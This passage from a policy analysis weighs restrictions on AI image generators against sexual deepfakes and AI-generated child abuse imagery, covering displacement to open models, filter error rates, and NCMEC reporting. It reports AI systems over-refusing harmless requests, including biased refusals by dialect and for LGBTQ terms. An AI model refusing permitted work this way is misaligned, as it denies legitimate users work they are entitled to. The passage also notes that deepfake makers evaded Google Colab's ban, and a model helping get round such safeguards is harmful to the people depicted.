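The FTC had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, to remind them of their obligations. The day after enforcement began, it warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools because they seemed to have no process for removal requests (FTC, 2026). These companies could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC told them to comply with the removal rules, a much smaller demand than to stop making fake nudes. A removal process also does little for a woman who doesn't know that someone has made a picture of her.

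The FTC's announcements give no figures for images removed, and no study seems to have compared deepfake sharing before and after May 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have released their data and code, so other researchers could extend the counts. The three sites would make a useful comparison because they handle removal requests differently. Website B seems to comply with most requests and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it will not host. 4chan explains how to make a request, but its posts usually disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request. If the duties push deepfakes towards sites that ignore the law, sharing should rise on Website A and fall on Website B.

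### What sharing reveals about where people make deepfakes

The number of posts in a deepfake section provides almost no evidence about which tools people used. A picture on Website A could come from an open-weight model, a nudify app, a chatbot or Photoshop, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not record which. The number of posts can also rise without anyone making a new deepfake, for example if people repost old videos from MrDeepFakes. Post counts also leave out images that people keep private.

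The tools used on MrDeepFakes itself are better documented. Han and colleagues found that most of the site's videos were made with DeepFaceLab or FaceSwap, two free, open-source programs that learn a face from thousands of pictures and put it on someone else's body. These programs are older than today's text-to-image models, but like open-weight models they can run on a private computer. Most of these makers therefore had not switched to open-source tools because of restrictions on closed image generators, and a stricter chatbot would not have affected them.

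Deepfake programs need a powerful graphics card, and members who couldn't afford one often used Google Colab, which lets people run their own code on Google's servers, partly for free. In May 2022 Google banned the training of deepfakes on Colab. The ban is a closer parallel to restricting a closed AI image service than the forum's closure is, because it removed a means of making deepfakes but left the audience in place.

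Members soon reported that Colab was disconnecting them. Some found ways to evade Google's detection and shared them. Others discussed paying a different cloud company or buying their own hardware, though some members could not afford a graphics card or the electricity. Han and colleagues conclude from these discussions that such bans do not end the abuse but make it considerably more expensive, which may deter people with less money or skill. They call this evidence anecdotal. They did not count how many members gave up after the Colab ban, and members who lost interest would have had little reason to tell the forum.

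## What do service-wide restrictions cost people who follow the rules?

Restrictions that make abuse harder also burden people who follow the rules, some more than others. A painter who works with nudes, or a nurse preparing a leaflet on breast examination, may run into a chatbot's filters every week, while someone who uses it to draw birthday cards may never notice them.

### Who pays, and how

Most obviously, service-wide restrictions block some legitimate requests. A sex educator may be unable to get an anatomical drawing. Satirists using DALL-E 3 could not ask for a politician by name. Limits on editing images of real people can also stop a woman from changing her own beach photograph, since the operator cannot easily tell whose picture it is. Other users get a different picture from the one they wanted. For example, an artist who asks for a nude may get a clothed figure if the operator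 softens the prompt before generating the image.

Identity checks also create errors. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction worldwide to apply stricter limits to accounts that seem to belong to minors. Some adults complained that ChatGPT had classed them as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*.

A paywall affects everyone who used a feature for free. About 35% of the Grok images sampled by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were not sexualised, which comes to roughly 1.6 million images in 11 days. When X restricted the tool to subscribers, people who wanted such images had to pay or use Grok's website instead.

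Monitoring is a less visible burden. OpenAI's reviewers examine what its classifiers flag, so a stranger may look at an intimate picture that broke no rule. Stored requests can also put users in danger. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) notes that same-sex sexual activity is a crime in 66 countries. A gay man in one of them has good reason not to leave erotic requests on a company's server. A mistaken ban may be the most harmful error, because the user can lose saved work and every other use of the account.

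### How often do image generators refuse harmless requests?

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on 1,800 prompts that sound risky but are harmless, sampled from 4,600 that the researchers wrote. DALL-E 3 refused one prompt that asked for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The researchers also wrote a harmful counterpart for nearly every prompt in the sample.

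| System | Harmless prompts refused, all topics | Harmless sexual prompts refused | Harmful sexual prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 68.0% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface | 18.5% | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an optional filter | 2.0% | 7.5% | 16.5% |

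To make the test hard, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts that another model often refused, so these refusal rates don't reflect everyday use. All five systems are also now old. The comparison between systems is more useful. Across all topics, systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless sexual prompts as DALL-E 3 did through the programming interface, while stopping almost the same share of harmful ones. Much of Imagen 3's extra strictness therefore seems to have added little protection. It might have added more against people who disguise their requests, which the test did not cover.

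Sexual deepfakes usually start from a photograph, so tests of image editing are more relevant here. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, applied nine standard instructions to each of 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe. Some instructions were neutral, such as improving the quality, some were to hide sensitive content, and the rest were harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 14.0% of the edits that the researchers considered benign, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 11.5%.

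Those figures include requests to obscure or anonymise something in an unsafe picture. Gemini and GPT each blocked about one in five of these, so a journalist who wants to hide a victim's face before publishing a violent photograph could be refused. Gemini blocked about 11% of benign edits to safe pictures, and GPT about 7%. Even those safe pictures came from a collection organised around risky themes. When Yang and colleagues tried 200 ordinary photographs, Gemini blocked 3.6% of benign edits.

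Requests with no obvious connection to nudity can fail too. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes, tested four generators with requests for everyday scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, and most of these failures were in the race, religion and profession categories. GPT Image 2 failed on 0.3% of the same requests. Some of the failures could be technical, but the gap suggests that a popular closed service does not need to refuse a fifth of such requests.

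### Do filters make more mistakes with some people?

The best recent evidence shows that a filter can wrongly flag harmless text more often in some dialects than in others. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite 2,400 harmless picture captions in five English dialects. A widely available open-source text filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of the captions in standard American English, 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English, although the scenes were the same. Random typing errors did not have this effect, so the filter was not just reacting to unfamiliar spelling.

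The bias affected only some dialects and some filters. The same filter treated Indian English like standard English and flagged Jamaican English less often than either. OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that scores text for harmful content, flagged about 0.2% of harmless captions in every dialect. No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, so the exact rates may not apply to real users.

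The clearest evidence on how image restrictions affect LGBTQ users comes from Datta and colleagues, who asked two systems to make 1,002 AI-generated faces look like members of particular groups, such as "Hispanic and gay". GPT Image 1 Mini refused 17% to 30% of these requests even after five tries, depending on the set of faces, while Gemini refused almost none. GPT refused requests containing "gay" more often than those containing "straight". It also sometimes refused a request and then accepted an identical one, which makes it hard for users to learn the rules.

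Datta and colleagues were more worried about the requests that the systems fulfilled, because the results relied on stereotypes. Refusing to make a face "look gay" may well be the right response. The uneven refusals would matter more if the word "gay" also led the systems to refuse a gay couple who wanted a wedding portrait, but the researchers did not test such requests.

The evidence that filters wrongly flag some body types more than others is weaker. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) explains that early nudity filters measured how much of a picture was skin-coloured, so they could mistake people in bikinis for pornography, especially people with larger bodies. This is a reason to test newer classifiers, but not evidence that they make the same mistakes, because they work differently.

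Generators may cause some of the errors themselves. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) describes bare skin as recurrent in generated pictures of women, and cites a finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data contained explicit terms. A woman who asks for an ordinary portrait could get no image if the generator adds nudity and a filter blocks the result.

The available results on whether mentioning a person's identity affects refusals more generally come from text models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals when prompts included a persona from a particular social group. False refusals fell sharply in newer Llama models but rose in Gemma 2, one version of which wrongly refused 13.18% of prompts in a task about offensive language. Image services may behave differently, but the contrast between these models suggests that developers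 can reduce this kind of error.

### Why a small error rate affects many people

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 100 million image requests a day, and 0.1% of them are abusive. Its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, so it stops 95,000 abusive requests and 1,998,000 legitimate ones. Only about one refusal in 22 is justified, even though the filter is right at least 95% of the time with both kinds of request, because legitimate requests are so much more common.

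The result depends heavily on the error rate for legitimate requests. At 0.1% instead of 2%, the filter would block 99,900 legitimate requests, or about one for each abusive request it stopped. The last two rows of the table apply rates from the studies above to the same invented traffic.

| Filter | Abusive requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate per abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
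| Invented, 2% error | 95,000 | 1,998,000 | 21 |
| Invented, 0.1% error | 95,000 | 99,900 | 1 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API (Kim and colleagues) | about 30,000 | about 210,000 | 7 |
| Gemini image editing (Yang and colleagues) | about 87,000 | about 3.6 million | 41 |

The last two rows are only illustrations. The harmful prompts in both studies covered many kinds of harm, not just sexual deepfakes, and Gemini's 3.6% error rate comes from a small set of photographs. The Moderation API had a low error rate, but it also missed about 70% of the harmful prompts. OpenAI's image services have further checks, so this is not the miss rate of the whole system.

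The ratio also depends on how common abuse is. If half of the 100 million requests were abusive, the filter with a 2% error rate would stop 47.5 million of them and block only 1 million legitimate ones. A strict filter can therefore be well justified during a surge like Grok's and much less so a few months later, once abuse is less common.

Stopping an abusive request should count for more than wrongly refusing a legitimate one. Someone who is wrongly refused usually loses a few minutes and can reword the request or use another tool. A sexual deepfake harms a person who had no say in it and who may never be able to remove every copy. If one deepfake is 100 times as bad as one wrongful refusal, the hypothetical filter with a 2% error rate does almost five times as much good as harm. It breaks even if a deepfake is 21 times as bad. Both figures assume that every abusive request the filter stopped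 would have become a deepfake and that nobody made the picture elsewhere.

It also treats refusals as evenly spread. Two million people losing a minute each is a different harm from a few thousand artists and educators being refused so often that they cannot use the service. There is no agreed way to weigh these harms against each other, but publishing the error rates would at least show people the trade-off a company was making.

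### What closed services allow adults to make

OpenAI barred erotic images across its tools in 2024. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI first planned to release it that December, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. In March 2026 the company put it on indefinite hold, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that, as of 6 September, the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

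Altman had said that the mode would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator, so it might not have relaxed the rules on images. OpenAI attributed the delays to other priorities. Thubron adds that investors were worried, and points to the trouble that undressing images had caused xAI. If xAI's trouble influenced OpenAI, abuse on xAI's service helped deprive OpenAI's adult customers of a feature they had been promised.

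Some of those customers were already complaining on OpenAI's user forum. In a thread titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, people said that refusals were sterilising art and asked for a mode with age checks. The title suggests that ChatGPT refuses things the written policy permits. A single thread cannot show how common this is.

xAI began with much looser rules, and its content limits of January 2026 covered only pictures of real people. Its later block on pornography applied only to British internet addresses, which suggests that adults elsewhere could still make sexual images of invented people.

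Other large providers are closer to OpenAI. Yang and colleagues compared the policies of three platforms, all of which prohibit unsafe sexual images, but the systems they tested still allowed 14.8% to 38.1% of edits to such images.

### Narrower measures

Instead of banning all sexual images, a service can restrict sexual edits of real people, as xAI eventually did. This rule targets the images that have a victim and leaves erotic artists free to draw invented adults. Operators can often recognise a prohibited request from its wording. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Gemini and GPT refused most harmful instructions, at almost the same rate whether the picture was safe or unsafe. The method is crude, however. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although OpenAI's moderation tool had given both the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that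 GPT was reacting to particular words.

Such a limit still affects people who edit photographs of themselves, and artists whose models have agreed. Proof of consent could help them. For a self-portrait, an operator could compare the photograph with a live picture of the user. For pictures of anyone else, it would have to contact the person depicted, because ticking a box, as on nudify sites, doesn't prove consent. For either check, the operator would have to handle faces and identities alongside sexual images, and a leak could be disastrous.

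Adult verification can keep children away from pornography and let adults make lawful erotica. But it checks only the user's age, not whether the person in the picture consented, so a verified adult can still try to make a nude image of a colleague. Verification would therefore work best alongside a limit on depicting real people. The operator would also have to make sure that a service that generates nude images of adults does not generate them of children, which is harder than refusing all nudity.

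Acting only against repeat offenders would spare compliant users most of these burdens. On Grok, prolific accounts produced a substantial part of the abuse, so banning them quickly might have prevented much of it. But an offender would already have made at least one abusive image before being banned, and could then open a new account. Bans therefore work better alongside a filter than in place of one, especially for AI CSAM, where no operator could defend allowing the first request.

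Companies can also edit an image or rewrite a prompt instead of refusing the request. *SafeEditor* (2025) presents a model that edits the unsafe part out of a finished image, and reports fewer unnecessary refusals than with ordinary filters. Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting prompts cut ChatGPT's refusals of harmless sexual prompts from 36.5% to 7.0%, but only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Editing doesn't help an artist who wanted nudity in the picture, though it may satisfy someone who never wanted it.

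Of these options, a limit on sexual edits of real people, combined with age checks for erotica, seems to burden compliant users least. It would still hinder people whose work depicts their own bodies or faces.

### How rules affect people who make open models

Model hubs also have rules, which affect developers as well as users. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share image models, nearly all as a hobby. One had trained a model on Afro hairstyles. Another made his own training set of traditional Korean dress because Stable Diffusion XL kept producing kimonos or something unrelated. The researchers showed them guidelines based on Civitai's, which prohibit models of real people and of minors, among other things.

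All 19 recognised that models for making abuse imagery or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause further harm. Twelve wanted platforms to act decisively against seriously harmful models, and some thought strict moderation would attract more users. Bans can directly benefit creators who follow the rules. One woman had come across harmful models while combining other people's work, so she tested models before using them to avoid passing the problem on through her own.

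Seven model makers objected to strict rules because they doubted they could guarantee the safety of their own models, not because they wanted to defend harmful ones. A hobbyist usually starts from a model someone else trained and can't see what people do with the result. Several model makers wanted clearer guidance on which training pictures were acceptable.

One man who made memes of footballers said that restrictions made sense because people misuse the platforms, but that a ban on models of real people could also block harmless jokes and limit creativity. Civitai's ban on real people removed lawful work like his along with the sexual deepfakes.

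Twelve of the 19 creators shared at least some of their models in private groups on the chat service Discord. They valued these groups because they offered advice and less exposure than a large public site, so rules had not necessarily driven them there. But if hubs made their rules much stricter, these creators would already have somewhere else to go. The sample is too small, and too dependent on volunteers and referrals, to show how common any of these views are.

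### Do compliant users leave for open models too?

Artists tired of refusals have a reason to switch to models they can run themselves. Yang and colleagues tested an image-editing model from Alibaba's Qwen family both through the company's service and on their own machine. The hosted version blocked 4.7% of benign edits, and the local one blocked none. The local version also carried out every harmful instruction, so abusers can use it just as freely.

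These studies don't show how many users who follow the rules move to open models. Cheng, Yang and their colleagues measured how systems respond to requests, not what people do after a refusal. Kang and colleagues interviewed people who already made open models, which excludes anyone who gave up after a refusal. The man with the Korean dress data started training because an existing open model drew the subject badly, not because a chatbot had refused him. Better control over the result may attract more creators than the absence of filters.

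Closed services are more convenient than open-weight models, and compliant users gain less from a private model than abusers do because they have nothing to hide. Some will stay and accept the refusals, while others will hire an illustrator or drop the idea. A company could learn more by asking users what they did after a refusal. Compliant users could answer honestly at little risk, so their departures are much easier to study than those of people who wanted sexual deepfakes.

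## How do prevented, displaced and undetected abuse add up?

Compliant users bear part of the cost of a service-wide restriction. Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how much abuse the restriction prevents, how much moves elsewhere, and how harmful the displaced abuse is. A simple account puts all of this on one scale:

net benefit = P − hD − L − C

P is the number of abusive images that the restriction prevents at the service, and D is the number that people make elsewhere because of it. The weight h is the harm of an average displaced image relative to an average prevented one. L is the harm from lost detection, since the operator of a closed service can no longer detect an offender who leaves it. C is the burden on compliant users. The unit throughout is the harm of one average prevented image.

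Suppose a restriction prevents 1,000 images and displaces 200, as in the worked example for the displacement quotient. If a displaced image is as harmful as a prevented one, the net benefit is 800 images before subtracting L and C. Displaced images would have to be five times as harmful as prevented ones to cancel the benefit, or four times as harmful if L and C together equal the harm of 200 prevented images.

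The result depends heavily on the displacement rate. Again ignoring L and C, each displaced image would have to be 20 times as harmful to cancel the gain if only 50 had moved, but only twice as harmful if 500 had moved.

Displaced images could well be worse. Someone with an open-weight model can train it on one woman's face and keep trying until the result is explicit and convincing. Displaced images could also be less harmful, because Grok posted its pictures where the victim's followers could see them. A similar picture that stays on a home computer is still a violation and may leak, but it does not humiliate her in public. For some former Grok users, h could therefore be below one.

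Counting images is also a simplification. The first fake nude to circulate in a school may do most of the damage to the girl in it, and 50 more of the same girl may add less harm than one picture of somebody new. An analyst also has to avoid counting the same harm twice. If h is high because nobody can trace the makers of private images, L should not include that harm again.

### Which offenders would move?

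Offenders could differ widely from the average of 200 displaced images per 1,000. The table splits the same totals among four kinds of people. The numbers are invented, and only their order reflects a judgement about who is most likely to carry on.

| Offender | Prevented at the service | Displaced | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager acting on impulse | 600 | 30 | 20 |
| Person targeting an ex-partner | 200 | 60 | 3.3 |
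| Seller | 200 | 110 | 1.8 |
| Committed maker of AI CSAM | 0 | 0 | none |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

A teenager acting on a dare may lose interest within minutes of a refusal. Someone who wants to hurt an ex-partner still wants to after a refusal, so he is more likely to try another tool. But he may need only one convincing image, so he is unlikely to produce many with it.

Sellers can spread the cost of switching to open-weight models over many customers. At the average advertised price of a custom video on MrDeepFakes, $87.50, ten orders would bring in $875, which could go towards a graphics card that a casual user would be unlikely to buy. But sellers also have to advertise and take payments, which gives police and payment companies a way to find them. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff cite recent prosecutions of people who made and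 sold such material.

The committed maker contributes nothing to either column because fear of being traced already keeps him away from hosted tools.

The weights can also differ between groups. If a displaced image is as harmful as a prevented one for teenagers, twice as harmful for people targeting an ex-partner and six times as harmful for sellers, the displaced harm comes to 810. The restriction would still be worth 190 images before accounting for L and C, but sellers would account for most of the displaced harm, so pursuing them directly might achieve more than making the filter stricter.

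Court records and interviews could test this ordering, but no published study seems to have used them to compare the four groups after a refusal. Court records would also over-represent people whom police could trace, and so probably people who used hosted tools. The evidence about people targeting ex-partners is especially thin. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), Common Sense Media's survey of American teenagers, found that just over a tenth of those who had seen AI-made sexual content had seen some showing a current or former partner. The survey did not establish who had made the content or why.

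### How teenagers find undressing tools

Teenagers are the best-studied group. Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Only 2% said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else, so the findings on methods come from just 24 people. Of these, 71% had learned of the tools through social media and 53% through a search engine (some named both). Seventy per cent had downloaded an app from their device's app store.

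Their reasons fit impulsive use fairly well. One 15-year-old boy was curious, and an 18-year-old woman had accepted a dare. But a 14-year-old wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him, and a person with that motive could keep trying after a refusal. About two-thirds had shared the images with somebody, including 30% who had shown people at their school, while 27% had shown nobody.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 24 people. Given sampling error alone, the true share who used an app store could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Thorn also did not ask whether a chatbot had refused them first, so the answers show how young people reach these tools but not how many use them because of a restriction.

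Estimates of how many teenagers make such images vary widely. The table adds a later survey by Thorn, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), and a study by Steel of George Mason University, *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026).

| Survey | When | Ages | What they had made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | Autumn 2024 | 13–20 | Deepfake nude of someone else | 2% |
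| Steel | January 2025 | 13–17 | Image of themselves with a nudify tool | 55% |
| Common Sense Media | Autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Any AI sexual content | 8% |
| Thorn | 2025 | 13–17 | Deepfake nude of someone else | 2% |

The surveys used different questions, which explains part of the gap. Common Sense Media included pictures of invented people and merely suggestive pictures, while Steel's 55% concerns images that teenagers made of themselves. But Steel also found that 36% had been the subject of an image made without their consent. In Thorn's two surveys, 6% and 4% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

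Steel's higher figures may be overstated. He drew his participants from a commercial panel, and only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed. Of the 936 young people who then started the survey, he excluded 264 because they gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17. That is more than a quarter, so some of the remaining answers may not come from teenagers either. Thorn's figures could be too low, because people may not admit to a stranger that they made a fake nude.

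If Thorn's estimate is more accurate, a small share of teenagers make these images of other people, but even 2% of American teenagers would be hundreds of thousands.

### What AI companies report to the American clearing house

The detection term, L, matters most for AI CSAM. American law requires companies to report suspected child abuse material on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes what companies sent to its hotline that year. No similar duty covers fake nudes of adults, so when a man who makes them leaves a closed service, the operator loses the chance to ban him, but the police usually lose no leads.

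NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These totals are a poor measure of how many abuse images people generated. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page breaks down the 2025 total. The categories add up to slightly less than 1.5 million because NCMEC rounds them.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
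| Other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users putting an abuse file through an AI tool, with no text prompt | 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a prompt to try to generate AI CSAM | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

About three-quarters of the reports therefore concerned training data. NCMEC classifies 182,000 reports, or about 12%, as involving offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI CSAM. This figure matches the sum of the three categories about users and images. In most of these reports, someone put an existing abuse file through an AI tool, and it is unclear how often the tool produced a new image. Less than 0.5% of all reports plainly concern users who generated or possessed AI CSAM.

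Confusion over reports labelled "Generative AI" lasted for months. In January 2026 Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher, explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick this single box for very different things. It can mean that a user made a new image, typed a request or uploaded a known abuse picture, or that the company found old material in its training data. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025 and said that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. Amazon also set its scanner to flag loose matches, so many of the files may not have been abuse material.

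Amazon's reports were almost useless to investigators. Fallon McNulty, who runs the hotline, complained that they barely indicated where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon replied that scans of training data cannot provide the detail that consumer products can, as Engadget reported in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. That is a reasonable explanation for not knowing the source of a picture on the public web, but NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had left out even the file and its digital fingerprint.

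Reports about users can be far more useful. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough to act on, usually details of the user, the images and a possible location. Other AI companies also fell short in 2025, when more than half of the reports from xAI, the chatbot company Character Technologies and the image-tool company Invoke AI lacked the information needed to locate the offence. NCMEC says Amazon and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

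Companies also rarely identify AI images as such. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000.

### How much detection does a restriction lose?

A good report can help police find an abused child as well as end one person's use of a chatbot. NCMEC says that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. If a restriction drives such an offender to a private model, police may lose their best chance of finding him. The harm from losing one such report could outweigh the benefit of preventing hundreds of images.

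However, a service that blocks a request can still keep a record of it, and the 30,000 reports of people who uploaded a file and tried to generate AI CSAM show that operators can report attempts. If a man uploads a child's photograph and the service refuses him, the operator can report him that day, and the report stands even if he moves to an open-weight model the next day. Operators lose more reports when people read about a new filter and never upload anything.

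How much those people matter depends on the operator. Police lose little when offenders leave a company that keeps no logs or sends reports without a location. L should therefore be large for a service that files detailed reports and close to zero for a typical nudify app. An operator can log a request without fulfilling it, so even a large L doesn't justify letting offenders generate abuse images to help police catch them.

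### Does friction stop casual abuse?

People who defend restrictions as friction argue that small obstacles are enough to deter most casual users. Curiosity and dares are weak motives, and some people don't realise they are about to commit a crime. In Thorn's first survey, 19% of respondents thought it was legal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a British survey in which 40% of adults believed AI CSAM was legal or were unsure. A refusal that explains the law could stop some of these people from looking for another tool.

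The best reply is that the next tool is often just as easy to use. A 17-year-old boy told Common Sense Media, "With no hurdles or anything you have to jump over ..." Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found 135 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's official app stores, using test accounts set up for a 13-year-old boy. The accounts could download dozens of them even with parental controls on. Pfefferkorn told CNN that removals by the stores and social networks had not kept up (Trivedi, 2026, *More teens are using generative AI to make explicit content*).

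People had downloaded the 135 apps 5.5 billion times, presumably often for ordinary editing. Many teenagers may therefore already have a suitable app on their phone, and the investigators found that installed apps kept working after the stores removed them.

This reply weakens the case for relying on a chatbot's filter alone, but it doesn't show that friction fails, because a teenager who switches from a chatbot to a free app has met almost no friction. A chatbot's refusal is more effective when the next tool is harder to reach, so removing apps from the stores would also make the chatbot's filter more effective. Friction has the least effect on the young people in Thorn's survey who learned of a tool on social media. Some of them may have had no plan to make a fake nude until they saw the tool, and so never asked a chatbot.

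### Do open models make closed limits irrelevant?

Sceptics argue that limits on closed services make little difference once capable open-weight models are available. They say anyone who really wants a sexual deepfake can still get one, so the limits inconvenience artists with almost no benefit.

The surge on Grok is the best reason to doubt this. People could already use open models and nudify apps, so if availability were all that mattered, an unrestricted Grok would have added few images. Yet Grok posted an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days. Even if only a tenth of them were sexual deepfakes, that is 300,000.

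Sceptics can argue that the most harmful material, including elaborate AI CSAM, comes from people who would never use Grok. That is a reason to spend more effort on model hubs, sellers and forums, but the pictures on Grok still cause harm.

### What does one more tool add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a more careful way to have this argument. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. Kapoor and colleagues ask about the marginal risk of releasing one openly, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists their six steps:

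1. Specify who might do what with the model.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that the model adds.
5. Assess how hard it is to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the test for open models, but it can also be applied to a closed service. For schoolboys who want fake nudes of classmates, the existing risk includes nudify apps in the official app stores, and the existing defences include store removals and the law. A chatbot that undresses people on request adds the images that boys would not have made with those apps. For committed makers of AI CSAM, the same chatbot adds little, while a better open video model might add a great deal. Applying the test shows how the two sides can reach opposite conclusions by thinking of different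 offenders.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to measure marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that the risk was low in some cases. Research on sexual deepfakes also falls short at the fourth step, because nobody has measured what people do after a service refuses their request.

The test has a weakness when several tools can replace one another. Suppose three equally convenient services all make fake nudes. If any one of them stops, its users move to the other two, so each company can truthfully claim that it adds no risk. But if all three stopped, much of the abuse would end. Companies that each judge only their own contribution would never act.

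Supporters of the test can reply that it can also be applied to many companies at once. An analyst could ask what all the mainstream services together would add if none had filters, which is a better question for a regulator. A single company can still use the narrower version to decide whether a very strict filter achieves more than a moderate one.

### Does AI CSAM replace worse abuse?

Some people argue that synthetic images could satisfy offenders who would otherwise seek out real abuse material or abuse a child. If so, blocking AI CSAM would cause some harm that the account above leaves out. Ó Ciardha and colleagues trace the claim to philosophers who wrote before today's image generators existed. These philosophers suggested that material made without a real child might not be inherently harmful and might prevent some contact offences by offering another outlet.

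Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject this as a description of AI CSAM. Much of the material does involve real children, because offenders use photographs of past victims, child actors or children they know. Some blackmail children with fabricated pictures, and teenagers use the tools to make images of classmates. Realistic images also take up investigators' time, since someone must work out whether the child in a picture exists and needs help. These harms occur regardless of how viewing the images affects the viewer.

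They also warn, on weaker evidence, that synthetic material may normalise abuse and lead some people towards worse offences. They cite a 2022 study in which people who used abuse material more often, or used more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. That is a correlation, and people with the strongest interest in children may do more of both. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence linking offending to beliefs that minimise the harm.

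The evidence for substitution has the same weakness. Some population studies found lower rates of sexual offending where pornography, including child abuse material, had become easier to get. But many other things change in a country over the same years, and none of these studies tested AI images. So neither side can say with confidence how AI CSAM affects the number of contact offences.

The harm to children whose faces appear in the images is already known, while the benefit is speculative, so the uncertainty does not favour both sides equally. The substitution argument also does not apply to a fake nude of a colleague, which always has a real victim.

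Ó Ciardha and colleagues leave open the possibility that carefully controlled synthetic material, which they distinguish from AI CSAM, might help some people avoid offending, provided it neither depicted real children nor drew on images of them. They want strict research before anyone tries this. Neither a public chatbot nor a downloaded model could provide that kind of supervision.
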